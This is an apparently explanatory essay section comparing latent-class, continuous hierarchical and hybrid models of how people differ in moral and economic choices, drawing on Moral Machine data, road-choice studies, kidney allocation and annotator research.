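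Longer records make it easier to tell the three types from the smooth population. With thirteen answers, the smooth population produces every count of young people spared, from 0 to 13, equally often, about 7% of the time. The three types produce a count of twelve in 10% of records and a count of nine in only 5%, so a large sample would show that three types don't fit. However, seven types would fit the thirteen answers exactly. A researcher who keeps adding types until the fit is good will find more of them as the records get longer.

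Haertel's *Continuous and Discrete Latent Structure Models for Item Response Data* examines a similar overlap in educational testing and gives conditions under which a model with two classes of people agrees with one in which ability varies continuously. Moral Machine dilemmas differ from one another, which makes it harder for one kind of model to match the other exactly, but a session includes only two dilemmas built around age.

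### A group norm that nobody holds

The opposite mistake is to fit a normal distribution to a population split into two opposed camps. Suppose half the population has a weight of +2 on sparing the young and the other half has −2. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance peaks at zero and has a standard deviation of 2. It places 38% of people between −1 and +1, where there is nobody, and its group norm of zero implies that people have no preference between sparing the young and sparing the old.

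This also affects the estimates for individuals. For example, the eight choices of one member of the +2 camp might, on their own, suggest a weight of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.5. The normal model shrinks this estimate to 1.28 because it assumes that many people are moderates. A latent-class model with the two camps already specified gives the person a 97% probability of belonging to the +2 camp, and averaging over both possibilities gives an estimate of 1.89.

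Wrongly assuming a normal distribution would matter much less with hundreds of choices per person. The hierarchical model's estimates would move towards +2 and −2, and a chart of them would show a gap even though the assumed distribution has none. The assumption distorts the estimates most when there are few choices per person, as in most moral data.

### A model with both

A hybrid model allows for types whose members differ from one another. Each type has its own mean and covariance matrix, and the distribution of weights in the whole population is

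p(w) = π₁ Normal(w | m₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K Normal(w | m_K, Σ_K)

Here π_k is the share of people in type k, m_k is their average weights, and Σ_k is the covariance matrix of their weights. We average the likelihood L_n(w) over this distribution to get the probability of a person's answers.

Both simpler models are special cases of the hybrid. With a single type, the hybrid becomes Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model. If all the covariance matrices are zero, everyone in a type has the same weights, and the hybrid becomes a latent-class model. If both conditions hold, it becomes the pooled model.

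*Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* presents a model of this kind for economic choices, where latent-class models usually assume that everybody in a class has the same preferences. The extra flexibility requires many more parameters. With 18 features, three types without internal variation need 56 parameters, a single continuous distribution needs 189, and a hybrid with three types needs 569. Giving all three types the same covariance matrix would reduce the hybrid's total to 227. Label switching also returns, because the types are interchangeable.

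Even the hybrid model doesn't fully settle whether people fall into types. Two equally common types with the same standard deviation form a single peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A skewed distribution may also need two normal distributions to describe it, even though it has no natural dividing point. A hybrid model with two types is therefore evidence of two distinct groups only if few people fall between them.

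### Two versions of one psychological model

Multinomial processing tree models explain an answer by a series of mental processes that each occur with some probability. One example is the CNI model, which Kroneisen and Heck used to separate concern for consequences from concern for norms. The traditional analysis assumes that the probabilities are the same for all participants, but psychologists can also sort participants into types or let the probabilities vary by degree from person to person.

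In *Hierarchical Multinomial Processing Tree Models*, Klauer (2006) proposes tests of this assumption. If it fails, his model sorts participants into latent classes, each with its own probabilities. In 2010 he published an alternative in which the probabilities, after a transformation, follow a multivariate normal distribution across participants. For the three parameters of the CNI model, it takes seven numbers to describe two classes and nine to describe the normal distribution, so neither version is obviously simpler.

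Both versions can explain why people who score high on one parameter tend to score high on another. Suppose half the participants follow consequences with probability 0.5 and norms with probability 0.7, while the other half do so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The two tendencies are then correlated across the whole sample but not within either class. The normal version would describe the same pattern with a positive covariance. A correlation between parameters therefore doesn't favour either version, and neither does a test showing that participants differ. Kroneisen and Heck's continuous model failed to reproduce some of the covariances in their data, which would be a good reason to try the version with classes.

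### Which model predicts better?

Economists have compared the two approaches. They call a logit model with continuously varying weights a mixed logit, and Kim and colleagues' model is essentially a Bayesian version of it. In *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Greene and Hensher (2002) fitted both kinds of model to the answers of 274 New Zealand drivers. Each driver chose 16 times among three hypothetical roads that differed in travel time, cost, tailgating and number of lanes. Greene and Hensher preferred the model with three classes to those with two, four or five.

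They report the log-likelihoods. The other columns follow from these and from the number of free parameters.

| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC, counting people | BIC, counting choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logit | 7 | −4,095.2 | 8,204.4 | 8,229.7 | 8,249.1 |
| Mixed logit | 7 | −3,594.6 | 7,203.2 | 7,228.5 | 7,247.9 |
| Three classes | 23 | −3,532.9 | 7,111.8 | 7,194.9 | 7,258.7 |

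The three-class latent-class model fits best, but it has 16 more parameters than the mixed logit. AIC favours the latent-class model. BIC does too if the sample size is the number of people, but it slightly favours the mixed logit if the sample size is the number of choices. The typical probability of the road a driver chose is 0.39 under the pooled model, 0.44 under the mixed logit and 0.45 under the latent-class model. Allowing for differences between drivers improved the fit a great deal, and it mattered much less whether those differences were modelled as classes or as continuous variation. These figures describe the choices used to fit the models, so they don't show which model would predict new choices better.

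The comparison was also uneven. In the mixed logit, only the weights on travel time vary between drivers, each between zero and twice its average. The weights on cost and tailgating and the basic preference for each kind of road are the same for everyone. The three classes can differ in all of these, and one of their largest differences is in the preference for a four-lane road with a median strip, which is weighted 3.07 in one class and −0.29 in another. The latent-class model may have done better because it let more preferences vary, rather than because drivers fall into types.

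*Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012) extends the comparison to five models and ten datasets. Besides latent classes and normal mixed logit, it includes models in which people differ in how consistently they choose, since these differences can look like differences in type when a model leaves them out. Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to model consumer heterogeneity?*, compare normal mixed logit with a mixture of normal distributions, which is the hybrid described above, and with a model that adds differences in consistency. They conclude from three datasets that the best model depends on the context. So a researcher who studies moral dilemmas can't assume that the model that fits best in research on roads or shopping will also fit best there.

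### What evidence would distinguish types from degrees?

The most direct test would use people who have answered many dilemmas. Researchers could fit a latent-class model, a normal hierarchical model and the hybrid to some of each person's answers, then compare the probabilities the models assign to the remaining answers. All three should use the same features and treat choice consistency the same way. Otherwise one model could predict better for reasons unrelated to whether people fall into types, as may have happened in the New Zealand roads comparison.

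Researchers could also test how predictions change as they add types to the model. If there are three types, a fourth should hardly help, and the three-type model should predict better than one with a single continuous distribution. If people vary smoothly, each new type should improve predictions a little, as long as there are enough data to estimate it, but the model should not predict better than a continuous model of the right shape. Omitting an interaction between features from the utility function can also create extra types, so the test requires a good utility function.

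Researchers could also look for gaps in the distribution of weights, but estimation error obscures them. Suppose there are two equal groups with average weights of +1 and −1, and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The groups would be easy to see if everyone's weight were known exactly. In the earlier example of shrinkage, thirteen choices left a standard error of 1.18, which is enough to merge the groups into a single hump. Two humps appear only after more than 24 choices, and even at 72 choices the dip between them is only about a quarter as deep as the humps are high.

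Finding the same types in two halves of one sample, or in a new sample from the same population, is weak evidence that the types are real, because a model that divides a smooth population into three will do so again. A population with different average views would be a better test. If the three types in the table above were real, a country that favors the young more might have more people of the third type, with everyone's weights still close to −2.1, 0 or +2.1. If people's weights instead followed a bell curve that was higher overall in that country, the weights of the fitted types would tend to be higher too. Real types could also differ between countries, so finding different weights would be less informative than finding the same ones.

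Comparisons between groups can also expose a faulty analysis. Bland's tutorial *Mixture models* estimates that 39% of the participants in the money-sharing experiment maximise the smaller of the two payoffs. When Bland fits the person-level model to men and women separately, the estimate is 98% for men and 2% for women. No combination of the men's and women's results gives the shares estimated for the full sample. The measure of fit is about −2,335 for the full sample but only −169 for the men and −9 for the women. Splitting a sample can't remove most of the misfit, so the separate analyses probably left out some of the data.

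### What the moral data allow

The Moral Machine does have some users with long records. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, selected users with between 100 and 500 responses, screened out bots and fitted a separate logit model to each person, with one feature for each of the twenty characters. In a random sample of 200 of these users, the average was 69 comparisons per person, about as many as in five sessions. (It may be below 100 because the public data store each dilemma as two rows.)

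Even with these longer records, separate models for each person predicted the remaining choices badly, with 60.1% accuracy and a log loss of 1.005. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, so lower is better, and always giving both options a probability of one half would score 0.693. The models evidently captured something about each person but were far too confident in their predictions. Adding all the interactions between pairs of characters reduced accuracy to 58.1% and nearly doubled the log loss.

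Wojtowicz and colleagues found many weights on both sides of zero, but these may not reflect opposed camps, because errors this large would scatter the estimates even if everyone agreed. If everyone had a true weight of 0.5 and the standard error were 1, 31% of the estimates would be negative. The models also leave out the traffic signals, so some of the apparent disagreement about characters may come from reactions to jaywalking.

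Wojtowicz and colleagues were studying ways to combine people's preferences, so they fitted neither types nor a group distribution. Either would probably improve the predictions by moderating the extreme estimates. The most promising way to compare the two models and the hybrid using existing data seems to be to fit all three to the same users and test them on the same held-out choices.

The result would apply to rather unusual people. A typical user answered about 14 dilemmas, and those who returned for several more sessions may care more about the subject, enjoy the site as a game or want to see what happens when they answer differently. A clear gap between their weights would still be evidence that some people fall into types, but the share of people in each type could not be applied to other users, let alone to the general public.

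Wojtowicz and colleagues also analysed data from the kidney studies of Boerstler, Keswani and their colleagues. These data include much longer records, with an average of 480 comparisons for each of 77 people. Separate models with five features predicted 87.8% of held-out choices, with a log loss of 0.285. Participants mostly agreed on whether a characteristic should count for or against a patient, but disagreed about how much. That looks more like variation by degree, although differences in consistency could produce the same pattern. A type that makes up a tenth of the population would have about eight members in a sample of 77, too few to establish that it exists.

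*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses far more data per person, but for a different task. Twenty-three trained annotators, who each labelled about 5,600 tweets on average, labelled a total of 35,108 tweets for whether they expressed any of five moral concerns, such as care or fairness, positively or negatively. Ren and colleagues compared a language model that made the same prediction for every annotator with two versions that also learned something about each one. They tested all three on new tweets and scored them by macro F1, which weights rare and common labels equally and has a maximum of 100.

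| Model | What it learns about each annotator | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Nothing | 62.6 |
| Bias only | How readily they use each label | 66.8 |
| Separate layer | How they interpret the text | 72.8 |

The improvement shows that annotators differ in ways that carry over to tweets they haven't seen. We can't tell from this study whether they fall into types or vary by degree, because it gives each annotator separate parameters and includes neither a group distribution nor a mixture.

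Ren and colleagues suggest that there may be "annotator types", such as people who find moral content in many tweets and people who are more cautious. They propose a model with groups of annotators as future work, but their results suggest that fitting one would be difficult. Two annotators had similar tendencies when labelling care and opposite ones when labelling fairness, so they might belong to the same type for one concern but not for the other. Some groups of annotators also had no tweets in common, which makes it hard to separate their views from the topics they were given. Also, an annotator can recognise that a tweet expresses loyalty without giving loyalty a high moral weight.

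### Types as a summary

Even if people vary continuously, types can be useful for describing them. The 189 parameters of a group distribution mean little to most readers, and a covariance matrix is hard to discuss at a public meeting. A few types show which priorities tend to go together and what they imply in particular cases. In the Australian triage study, for example, the survival-first class and the class that also values youth would often give the last bed to different patients, a conflict that a pooled model would not show.

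Train's 20 types of car buyer were also a convenient approximation. Income brackets are similarly artificial, and people accept them as long as the tables state clearly where each one begins and ends.

Moral types are more likely to mislead because they sound like descriptions of character. In the earlier example, a latent-class model divides a smooth population into three types. If we sort people into these types by how readily they spare the young, the "indifferent" type contains everyone who spares them with a probability between 0.28 and 0.72. Someone who spares the young 70% of the time shares this label with someone who does so 30% of the time, but not with someone who does so 75% of the time. The number of types also depends partly on how many questions each person answered, which has nothing to do with their morals.

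Whether this matters depends on what the summary is for. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if a decision system is meant to maximise total utility, and people's utilities are linear and comparable, the best decisions depend only on the average of everyone's weights, so it makes no difference whether those weights form types or vary smoothly. But they also consider systems that must keep every person's utility above a floor, and for these the extremes matter. In the smooth population, 3.6% of people have weights above +4 or below −4, while the most extreme types are at +2.1 and −2.1. A designer who checked only that each type was above the floor could miss the people with the strongest views.
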